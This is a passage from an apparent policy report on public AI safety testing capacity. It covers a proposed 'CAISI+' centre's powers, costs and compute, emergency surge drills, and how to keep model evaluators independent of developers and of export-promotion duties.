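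These accounts rest on unnamed sources. The change could help findings reach the president sooner, and it might bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress results that displease the technology industry. They have some reason for concern, since Cairncross's office reportedly asked developers in September to withhold new models from UK AISI. An office that decides who may test a model should not also manage the testers.

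Less is clear about the EU AI Office. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Office was one of the three bodies that ran the hacking tests. It therefore had people who could run agent evaluations in 2025, but a planned exercise on public benchmarks is weak evidence of how many it could assign to an emergency, or how quickly.

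### The "CAISI+" proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger American centre, "CAISI+", with emergency assessment as one of its three main functions. Its director would by law be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials.

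The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would need 128 to 512 advanced processors in a facility able to resist attacks by foreign states, and the national laboratories would supply extra computing for less sensitive work. That is enough processors to host 8 to 32 copies of a model with about a trillion parameters, based on the earlier estimate of sixteen H200s per copy. A surge team needs only a small part of this, and most of the rest would serve the centre's research and ordinary evaluations.

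The running costs are in line with other proposals. Mahmood asks Congress for $50 million to $100 million a year, and IFP estimates $84 million. But the centre's current budget is still the $10 million that the federation listed for mid-2025. The plan's target of full capacity by early 2027 can no longer be met.

The order of work is also a weakness. Construction of the secure facility would begin only 12 to 18 months into the plan, and the centre would use the Energy Department's classified computers until the facility was ready. The proposal includes protocols for emergency access to models in the first six months, but its timetable contains no drills. Congress could start with cheaper steps, paying for the $6.6 million of equipment and two drills a year in borrowed rooms. The team's experience could then guide the design of the building. If Congress never paid for the building, a surge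 team could still run unclassified tests.

The direct line to the president is worth having whatever the budget. It would give ministers the speed that supporters of White House control want, while the centre stayed in the Commerce Department. The federation also proposes a five-year authorisation and a third-year review by the Government Accountability Office, which would both make it harder to reorganise the centre quietly.

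### Who should own the equipment

Developers have the most computing and expertise, but they cannot credibly own the equipment used to evaluate their models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out rules for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these rules, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access.

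Private evaluators may struggle to meet these conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. A public institute is in a stronger position because its income does not come from developers. It should protect this independence by paying for its own processors and model use, since a company could withdraw free credits after an unwelcome result.

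Governments also have conflicts of interest. Mahmood wants CAISSI to evaluate models for national security risks, support American AI exports, and act as the industry's "front door" to government. A centre with these duties would have a reason to play down a danger in an American model it was helping to sell abroad. If one department must both evaluate models and support exports, different people should do each job, and the evaluators' budget should not depend on export success.

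A permanent public testing institute with its own budget line, a director on a fixed term and a legal right to publish is probably the best owner. Ministers would receive its findings first but could not edit them. When a result has to stay secret, the institute could send the same text to ministers and the national auditor at the same time, so that the auditor has a record if officials later describe it differently. The auditor could also mark the drills, because an institute that marks its own drills has a reason to choose an easy model.
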